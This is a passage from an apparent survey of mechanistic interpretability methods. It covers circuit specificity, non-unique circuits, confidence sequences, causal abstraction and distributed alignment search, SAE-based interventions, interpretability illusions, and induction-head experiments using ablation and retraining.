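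The claim a circuit supports therefore depends on the type of ablation used to test it. With mean ablation, the name circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between names, given that it is about to output one. The circuit would also have to explain why the model outputs a name at all if it were tested with zero ablation.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can be faithful and necessary for a task without being specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific if ablating it reduces performance on that task more than on others.

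They used six tasks, including addition, the name task and ARC, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the examples. They did this once with heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and once with single MLP neurons:

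| | Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits were fairly specific but inconsistent. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested only in Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neurons.

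The circuits lack specificity partly because the units are large. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, so a circuit with 10% of these 234 components has about 23. MLP layers made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models. If two tasks each select about 22 of the same 26 layers, they have to share at least 18. A whole MLP layer does many jobs, so this overlap is better evidence about the layers than about whether tasks have separate mechanisms. The problem also appears in Llama-3.2-3B, where all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the start of the text, whatever the task.

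The choice of discovery method also changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. When the components were heads and MLP layers, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Circuits can be compared by how many edges they share, or by whether the circuit for one task can perform another. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) made both comparisons in five models, using five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, and five that need knowledge or reasoning. The circuits for the form tasks shared few edges with one another, but they performed each other's tasks better than they performed the knowledge and reasoning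 tasks. Circuits with different edges can apparently do related work, so low overlap alone does not show that two tasks use different mechanisms.

### More than one answer

Even if a circuit passes every test, another circuit might pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

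They listed all the subnetworks and found many that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For a given subnetwork, they found several valid ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. They found perfect matches for more than one algorithm in the same network, and several places where each one fitted.

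XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit them all. A language model faces far more varied prompts, which should rule out more candidates, but it also has vastly more components from which to build them. We can't infer from the XOR result how many circuits a language model has for a task, but the result does show that a perfect score on these tests does not guarantee a unique explanation. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which algorithm the model uses, though Méloux and colleagues note that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model.

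Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, looked for the same problem in Mamba-2, a language model that carries a fixed-size state through the text instead of attending to earlier tokens as a transformer does. A gate in each head controls how strongly a token writes to that state. The gates respond strongly to boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker at the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang registered their main experiments and several predictions in advance.

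They selected two sets of heads: set A contained heads whose gates responded specifically to the start of the text, and set B contained the heads with the highest activations. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. The table shows how much more ablating each set raised the model's loss than ablating the same number of random heads did. The differences are in nats, and a rise of 1 nat divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7.

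| Model and prediction | A | B | A without the shared heads | B without the shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first tokens of the text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, first tokens of the text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Ablating either full set does clear damage, so a researcher who had tried only one selection method might have concluded that the heads it selected were the whole circuit. The evidence for two separate circuits is weaker. When the shared heads are left out, there is only one row of the table in which ablating either set does more damage than ablating random heads. In the other three rows, ablating one of the sets does no more damage than ablating random heads.

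Even in that row, A and B could be two parts of one larger circuit, since ablation shows only that the model does worse without each set. To show that they are alternatives, Jiang and Zhang would have to keep each set in turn, ablate the other heads, and find that the model still works. The experiment does establish that set A is incomplete. The finding may also be particular to Mamba-2, because four Pythia transformers did not show a comparable pattern.

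One of Jiang and Zhang's registered predictions failed. They expected at least three of four other measures of this boundary response to pick out roughly the same heads as their own measure, with an overlap above 0.4. The overlaps were 0.07 to 0.15, where chance gives about 0.05. Researchers using different measures would therefore have chosen mostly different heads to ablate.

### Guarantees when researchers look at the results early

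Circuit scores are averages over a sample of prompts and interventions, and researchers often check the average while they are still collecting results. If they stop when the score is high, an ordinary 95% confidence interval is no longer reliable, because each check is another chance to get a high score by luck. They may also test more of the cases where a circuit seems to fail, which biases the average downward.

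Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts two statistical tools to these problems. The first is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average at the same time with a probability of at least 95%. A researcher can check it after every run and stop at any point. For $n$ scores between 0 and 1, an ordinary interval that makes no assumption about their spread extends

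$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the average, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 2{,}000$, this is 0.030. The simplest confidence sequence divides the 5% among all possible stopping points, which widens it to 0.070. A more elaborate version narrows the interval when the scores vary little, and on GPT-2 small's name task it came to about 0.005.

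The second tool corrects the average score when a researcher tests suspected failures more often than they would normally occur. The researcher has to state in advance how likely each intervention is in the population of interest. If an intervention has a probability of 1% but makes up 15.7% of the samples, the method gives each of its scores a weight of 1/15.7, or about 0.064, so that the extra sampling doesn't distort the average. To stop any weight from becoming too large, the method always draws a fixed share of its samples from the original population. The method is more useful for finding failures than for confirming high scores. In a test on image classifiers, it roughly doubled the number of runs needed to confirm a high score, from 64 to 131.

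The guarantee has several conditions:

- The scores have to lie within fixed limits. Asiaee therefore sets any recovery below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.
- The prompts have to be independent draws from the population that the claim is about.
- The researcher has to choose how to sample each intervention before seeing its score.
- The claim has to concern one quantity chosen in advance. Someone who tests 100 circuits and reports the best one needs a stricter threshold.

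Under the first condition, a circuit that triples the logit difference on every prompt would get a perfect score of 1, even though it behaves quite differently from the model. Given the spread that Miller and colleagues found between prompts, researchers should report how many scores they cut off.

Asiaee also ran simulations to check how often the intervals contained the true value. The narrower intervals did so in 93% to 100% of runs across several settings, with 500 runs per setting. The paper describes this as at or above the intended level, but 93% is below the 95% level used in the other experiments. With several settings tested, the lowest result could fall that far by chance.

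On the name task, confirming a recovery of at least 0.95 took 357 samples for a circuit of 13 heads and 840 for the three name mover heads alone. Average recovery was almost the same, at 0.972 for the larger circuit and 0.964 for the three heads. The test copied the three heads' activations from a clean run, where earlier heads had already directed them to the right name, so the result doesn't show that the three heads do the whole task.

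## Intervening on variables inside a representation

A head or layer produces one vector per token, and that vector usually carries several pieces of information. At the token "Paris", for example, the residual stream may carry the city's country, continent and language. Patching in the whole vector from "Tokyo" changes all three, so the experiment can't show which part of the vector carries the continent. To study one causal variable (one quantity in a proposed algorithm), researchers need to change only the part of the vector that carries it.

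McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose a formula for how one vector can hold a whole sentence. Adding up one vector per word isn't enough, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. They therefore pair each word's vector $f_i$ with a vector $r_i$ for its role, such as subject or object:

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + c$$

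The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. $W$ and $c$ turn the result into a vector of the right size. McCoy and colleagues replaced the real activations in seven large language models with ones computed from this kind of formula, and the models' behaviour changed little. They could also edit a single pair. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the activation for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

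### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a model if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

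where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the model's states and interventions into the algorithm's. The left side intervenes on the model and then translates the result. The right side translates first and intervenes on the algorithm. The two have to agree for every input $x$ and every intervention.

This approach, which Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where", starts from an algorithm and looks for its variables in the model, whereas circuit discovery starts from the components. Researchers can't try every intervention, so they test a sample of interchange interventions. Each one takes a variable's value from a run on one input, the source, and inserts it into a run on another, the base. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of these swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same output.

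Mueller and colleagues use two-digit addition as an example in MIB, their interpretability benchmark. The proposed algorithm has a carry variable, which is 1 if the last digits sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25, which equals 42, and 0 for 30 + 47. Changing the carry in 17 + 25 to 0 gives 32, because the tens digits now add up to 3 and the last digit is still 2. If the researcher has found the part of the activation that holds the carry, copying that part from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 as well.

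The first row below is that example, and the other inputs and all the model outputs are invented:

| Base | Source | Algorithm after the swap | Model after the swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 32 | 32 | yes |
| 13 + 24 | 18 + 35 | 47 | 47 | yes |
| 26 + 38 | 41 + 52 | 54 | 64 | no |
| 52 + 31 | 20 + 14 | 83 | 83 | yes |

The IIA is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The last row is weak evidence because both sums have a carry of 0, so a patch that did nothing would also match. In about half of randomly chosen pairs, the two sums have the same carry, so an IIA of 50% could mean that the patch has no effect.

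### Distributed alignment search

The part of an activation that carries a variable need not be a set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons, with values

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron stores the first input. The base is (0, 1), with hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), and the source is (1, 1), with hidden values (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first neuron from the source gives (0.60, 0.94). These sum to 1.54, so the network still answers "false". An algorithm whose first input had changed to 1 would answer "true", so the guess is wrong.

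The network does store the first input, but along a direction that involves both neurons. To swap the value along one or more directions, researchers compute

$$b + R^{\top}(Rs - Rb)$$

where $b$ is the base activation, $s$ is the source activation and $R$ is a matrix with $k$ rows, one per direction. The rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are at right angles to one another. $Rs$ and $Rb$ are the values of the two activations along those directions, and $R^{\top}$ turns the difference back into a change to the whole activation. Everything at right angles to the $k$ directions keeps its base value.

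In the example, $R$ has the single row (0.94, 0.34). $Rb$ is 0 and $Rs$ is 1, which are the first inputs. The new activation is (−0.34 + 0.94, 0.94 + 0.34), or (0.60, 1.28). Its entries sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

For a language model, nobody knows the right directions in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, learns them from pairs of inputs. The algorithm supplies the correct output after each swap, and gradient descent adjusts $R$, but not the model's weights, to make that output more likely. The researcher must still choose the layer, the token position and $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search for $k$ with a learned mask.

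Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found directions for both within-pair comparisons with an IIA of up to 100%, while a direct search over groups of neurons reached 60%. DAS did not succeed with every algorithm, since an alternative that stored the identity of the first object scored about 50%, which is chance. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the training pairs and are the best of three runs.

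The second test shows that even an IIA of 100% can be misleading. The model was a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS found a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 100%. The team then split the subspace, the set of directions that DAS had found, into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. Apparently, the subspace holds the two words, and later layers compute whether one entails the other. In the equality network, by contrast, when the team looked for the first object's identity inside the variable for the first comparison, the IIA was about 50%.

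DAS might also find directions that work by chance in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues tested this on untrained networks. DAS could not raise the IIA in small ones, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. Activations in language models have thousands of numbers, so running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is a useful control.

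### SAE features and MIB's causal variable track

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break activations into features, offer another choice of directions, because each feature has its own direction $d_i$. To swap a chosen set $S$ of features, a researcher can compute

$$b + \sum_{i \in S} \big(f_i(s) - f_i(b)\big)\,d_i$$

where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. Written this way, the swap also leaves in place whatever part of the base activation the SAE failed to capture. The main difference from DAS is where the directions come from. Researchers train an SAE without any particular algorithm in mind, so its directions can't adapt to make a wrong hypothesis look right. They may also fail to match the variable under study.

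MIB's causal variable track compares these units on the same tasks. Mueller and colleagues tested DAS against swapping neurons, SAE features or principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. For these three, a learned mask chose which ones to swap, so only the selection depended on the algorithm. They also tried swapping the whole vector. They dropped inputs that the model got wrong and measured IIA at every layer of the residual stream. The table gives some of the averages across layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

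| Unit | Position of the right answer, science questions, Gemma-2 | Position of the right answer, colour questions, Llama-3.1 | Carry in addition, Llama-3.1 | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 76 (88) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) |
| Neurons | 63 (80) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) |
| SAE features | 54 (70) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
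| Whole vector | 43 (74) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) |

SAE features had a lower average IIA than plain neurons in all 16 combinations of variable and model with an SAE result, by about 7 points on average. DAS beat neurons in 15 of the 16, also by about 7 points. DAS's lead over the other methods isn't surprising, because it was the only one that could fit its directions to the algorithm. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more informative because both used the same kind of mask, but it covers only two public collections of SAEs and variables that the researchers already had in mind. An SAE could still be useful for suggesting variables that nobody had thought of.

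Swapping the whole vector sometimes works better than DAS. On the science questions in Gemma-2, it reached 100% at the best layer when the variable was the answer itself, compared with 94% for DAS. Apparently little else in the vector matters at that layer. When the variable was the position of the answer, swapping the whole vector reached only 74%, compared with 88% for DAS.

Subspaces also helped on GPT-2 small's name task. Mueller and colleagues studied the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, treating the name's position in the sentence and its identity as separate variables. They measured the squared error between the algorithm's predicted logit difference and the model's. Assigning each variable to whole heads gave errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. Using DAS to assign them to subspaces reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. Much of the error remained,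 so the two variables are at best an approximate account of what these heads do.

DAS did poorly on the carry variable, averaging 31% in Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues consider no better than chance, and 54% in Llama-3.1. A patch that did nothing would score about 25%, because half of the test pairs were random and the other half always required a different answer. Llama may have done better because it treats a multi-digit number as one token, whereas Gemma splits numbers into digits. The models may not use a carry variable, or they may store one in a form that no set of linear directions can capture.

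### Dormant pathways and unnatural activations

A high IIA can be misleading if the patch changes the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues raised this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose a network's input $x$ is either −1 or 1, its three neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first neuron carries the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, because it is always 0, though changing it would change the output. Only the third carries the input to the output.

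| Run | Neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Source | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Base with the third neuron patched | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Base patched along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

Both patches turn the base output into the source output, so both have an IIA of 100%. The second patch reads the difference between the two inputs from the unused first neuron and writes part of it into the dormant second neuron. The DAS objective does not favor the third neuron, because both directions give the right output.

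A researcher who knows which directions the later layers ignore can distinguish the two cases by removing the ignored part of the patched direction and testing the rest. For the misleading direction, only the second neuron remains. It is 0 in both runs, so patching it does nothing. Patching the third neuron alone still works. Makelov and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with larger subspaces on the name task.

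Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so a test based on it can reject good ones. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its subspaces. If they are right, illusions may be rarer than the original examples suggest. But the small network shows that they can occur, so a high IIA alone doesn't rule them out.

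A patched activation unlike any that occurs naturally is a warning sign. In the example, (0, 1, −1) never occurs on a normal input, because the second neuron is always 0. But the correct patch also creates an unnatural activation, (−1, 0, 1), in which the first and third neurons have different values. This never happens in an ordinary run, but it is harmless because no later computation uses the first neuron.

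*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines interventions that produce unnatural activations. It describes DAS as dividing an activation into a subspace for each variable and a "behavioural null-space" for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. An unnatural value in the null-space can't change the output, but one outside it could activate a dormant pathway. Measuring how far patched activations are from natural ones is therefore a useful first check, but researchers also need to know whether later layers respond to the difference.

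### Nonlinear maps

DAS can find a variable only if the model encodes it in a linear subspace. To look for variables encoded in other ways, researchers can replace $R$ with a more flexible invertible function, which the definition of causal abstraction allows. They apply the function to the base and source activations, replace some of the resulting base values with the source values, and apply the inverse to get back to an ordinary activation.

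*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without limits on the function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof makes some technical assumptions, mainly that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output. An activation then identifies its input exactly, so a sufficiently complex function could look up the two inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer. Because the function itself would run the algorithm, the match would not be evidence of how the network solves the task.

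The proof shows only that such a function exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one can be learned. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a version of the name task. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver in the second part of the sentence is the first or the second person named. With an invertible neural network as the function, they reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex function reached a nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint they tested.

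With linear functions, IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy during training. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear results seem more trustworthy, but they acknowledge that they cannot formally justify this intuition. Even the linear functions sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the functions had learned part of the task.

Testing the function on new material helps show whether it has memorized its training examples. When the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences, the nonlinear function had low IIA, apparently because it had memorized how to handle particular names. If a function works for new names, memorization is less likely, but comparing the trained model with an untrained copy still helps.

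Limiting the search to linear functions would be a problem if models often store variables in other ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers have found such cases in small recurrent networks. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that large models don't store variables this way, because most searches have used linear methods. Sutter and colleagues advise using a linear function if there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise weighing the function's accuracy against its complexity. A claim that a model implements an algorithm depends on the limits placed on the function, so researchers should report those limits along with the IIA.

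### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If a causal variable is part of how a model gets the right answer, it should help predict when the model will be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They used DAS on ordinary prompts to find the variables, then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, such as translating them or adding typos. These changes made the model less accurate.

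Their main method is counterfactual simulation. To judge the model's answer to a new prompt, they copied the variable from that run into runs on several ordinary prompts that the model had answered correctly. They then checked how often the output changed as the algorithm predicted. On the name task, the variable is the position of the right name, so if its value for the new prompt is "first", the model should output the first name in each ordinary sentence. If this works in nine of ten sentences, it is stronger evidence that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct than if it works in five.

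They compared this with two other predictors. One was the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its output tokens. The other was a probe trained on the last token of the prompt to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The scores are the chance that a predictor ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5:

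| Task and change to the prompts | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence, best version | Probe on the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price within a range, another currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Facts about entities, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
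| MMLU exam questions, added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests with changed prompts, and Huang and colleagues put its average improvement over earlier methods at 13.84%. Its advantage was much smaller on ordinary prompts, where the probe did better on the price task (0.955 against 0.907) and confidence did better on MMLU (0.810 against 0.785). On MMLU, the algorithm covered little more than the multiple-choice format, because the questions range from law to abstract algebra. Its lead on the reworded instructions is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.056 across runs.

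Part of the improvement may come from the method rather than from the causal variables. Counterfactual simulation runs the model once for every ordinary prompt it uses, so it needs several times as much computation as the confidence score. The team also trained probes on the causal variables and on other parts of the activations, which allows a fairer comparison. On the changed prompts, the probe on the causal variables scored higher in seven of ten tests. On the name task, it scored higher after translation (0.806 against 0.541) but lower after rewording (0.665 against 0.749). So causal variables seem to be better predictors in general, but less consistently than the results for counterfactual simulation suggest.

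Huang and colleagues also found that subspaces with a higher IIA on ordinary prompts were generally better at predicting whether the model was right, until IIA came close to 100%. Some subspaces in early layers had a very high IIA but were poor predictors on the changed prompts. This is probably because the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right, so its mistakes must arise in later steps.

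## Retraining with one component or mechanism changed

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that ablating a component in the final model can only show that the component is necessary at that checkpoint. To find out whether an ability could have developed without the component, researchers have to repeat the training run with the component missing, or with a change that makes the component easier or harder to learn.

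The two tests can give different answers:

| | Retrained without the component, the model still learns the task | Retrained without the component, the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation harms the trained model | The model relies on the component, but training can find another route | The model relies on the component, and learning needs it |
| Ablation does no harm | The task doesn't depend on the component | Learning needs the component, which later becomes redundant or falls out of use |

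### Induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers have applied both tests to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and the current token is a later "Mr", an induction head attends to the earlier "Dursley" and raises the logit of "Dursley". This normally takes two layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer first records at the position of "Dursley" that the preceding token was "Mr". The induction head then attends to positions that carry this information.

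To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1.

These heads became well known as a possible explanation of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of the prompt. Researchers measure it in two ways. The token-loss difference is the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, so it is positive if extra context helps. Few-shot accuracy is how often the model answers correctly after a few worked examples. In extractive few-shot tasks, the answer is in the prompt. In abstractive ones, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model has to produce the answer, "Cairo", itself.

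Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked dozens of models through training. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed during the same period. They cautioned that the two changes could have a common cause. For example, the models might be learning at that point to combine heads in different layers, which would help many mechanisms at once.

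### What trained models rely on

When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared, as measured by token-loss difference. They didn't run this test on their largest models.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested larger models on few-shot tasks. They took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with averages. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about 10 of 1,024 heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

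The table shows accuracy on two of their tasks with ten examples; guessing gives 50%. In the letter task, the model should label a string "Foo" if it repeats two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it is random. In the word task, the labels separate fruit–animal pairs such as "grape shark" from furniture–profession pairs such as "couch soldier".

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
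|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, words | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Another experiment left the heads in place and only blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Blocking this attention in 1% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, so most of the damage from removing the heads comes from losing that attention pattern.

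*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) argues that ablations like these also remove a different mechanism, function-vector (FV) heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital". To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task. They then patch in a head's average activation from prompts with correct answers and measure how much this helps the model give the right answer.

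Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But the scores are correlated, and FV heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating more induction heads also removes more FV heads.

They therefore repeated the ablations, leaving out any induction head that was also among the top 2% of FV heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads that were not top induction heads still reduced it a lot. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than ablating FV heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

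This is good evidence that heads specialised in induction contribute little to few-shot accuracy in larger models. It doesn't show what the heads that score high on both measures do, because the exclusion leaves their induction behaviour intact along with everything else they do. The choice of task may also explain part of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. In their tasks, the right label appears among the examples, so copying it helps.

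Yin and Steinhardt also looked at saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores early on, and these scores fell as their FV scores rose. They found no head that changed in the other direction. They suspect that induction is a stepping stone to the FV mechanism, and suggest removing induction heads during training to test this. Ablating heads in the finished model can't test it, because the FV mechanism may no longer depend on induction by then.

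### Making induction heads easier to form

Olsson and colleagues had already tried one intervention on training. In a one-layer model, the key vector that a head would use to find "Dursley" contains nothing about the preceding "Mr", so an induction head can't form. Their "smeared key" modification mixes each key with the previous one:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

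Here each head learns a single number $\alpha$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. A head that does not benefit from the previous key can learn a weight close to 1 and behave like an ordinary head. The baseline was the same model without the mixing.

With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the large token-loss difference that they otherwise lack, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. The one-layer result helps with the common-cause problem because learning to combine layers can't be the cause in a model with only one layer.

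Still, the modification gives heads access to any pattern involving two adjacent tokens, so it could help mechanisms other than induction. It also makes induction heads easier to learn rather than preventing them from forming, so it can't show that in-context learning needs them. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, and they warned against strong conclusions about large models.

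### Holding activations fixed throughout training

Induction heads form suddenly, even though training changes the weights gradually. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues investigated this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), using a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. The model saw two labelled images, then a third from the same class as one of them, and had to give the matching label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the model couldn't memorise them. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time, while the model only narrowed the answer down to the two labels in the prompt, and then rose quickly to 99.99%.

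Singh and colleagues first ablated second-layer heads in a trained model. Removing any head except the strongest made almost no difference to accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered it by about 1 point, so the others could nearly replace it. Keeping only the strongest gave about 98% accuracy. They then retrained the model from the same starting weights, once for each second-layer head, with only that head active in the layer throughout training. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy, but more slowly than the full model. So the task doesn't need several induction heads, but having them speeds up learning, which ablating the finished model could not have shown.

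They used clamping to explain the sudden improvement. Clamping sets chosen activations at every training step to the values that a perfectly working part would produce, while the rest of the network learns as usual. This is in effect denoising applied to training instead of to a single run.

A simplified version of their toy model, with three numbers in place of three vectors, shows why this is useful. Suppose a network succeeds only if three parts $a$, $b$ and $c$ all work, and its loss is

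$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent then changes $a$ at a rate of $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01, because $a$ has little effect while $b$ and $c$ are small. The loss therefore stays flat until all three have grown, and then falls quickly. With $b$ and $c$ clamped at 1, the rate starts at 0.9, about 90 times as fast, and the distance to the solution shrinks smoothly. A smooth curve under clamping therefore suggests that the part still being learned doesn't depend on several unfinished pieces.

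Singh and colleagues clamped different parts of the circuit in a model with one induction head:

| Part clamped to work perfectly | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | A long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| The attention of one previous-token head | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer contributes | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
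| Copying, plus the first layer's contribution | Close to smooth |
| Finding the right label, including the first layer's contribution | Smooth |

They concluded that three parts interact: passing on the previous token, matching it with the current one, and copying the result. Researchers had mostly focused on matching and treated copying as the easy part.

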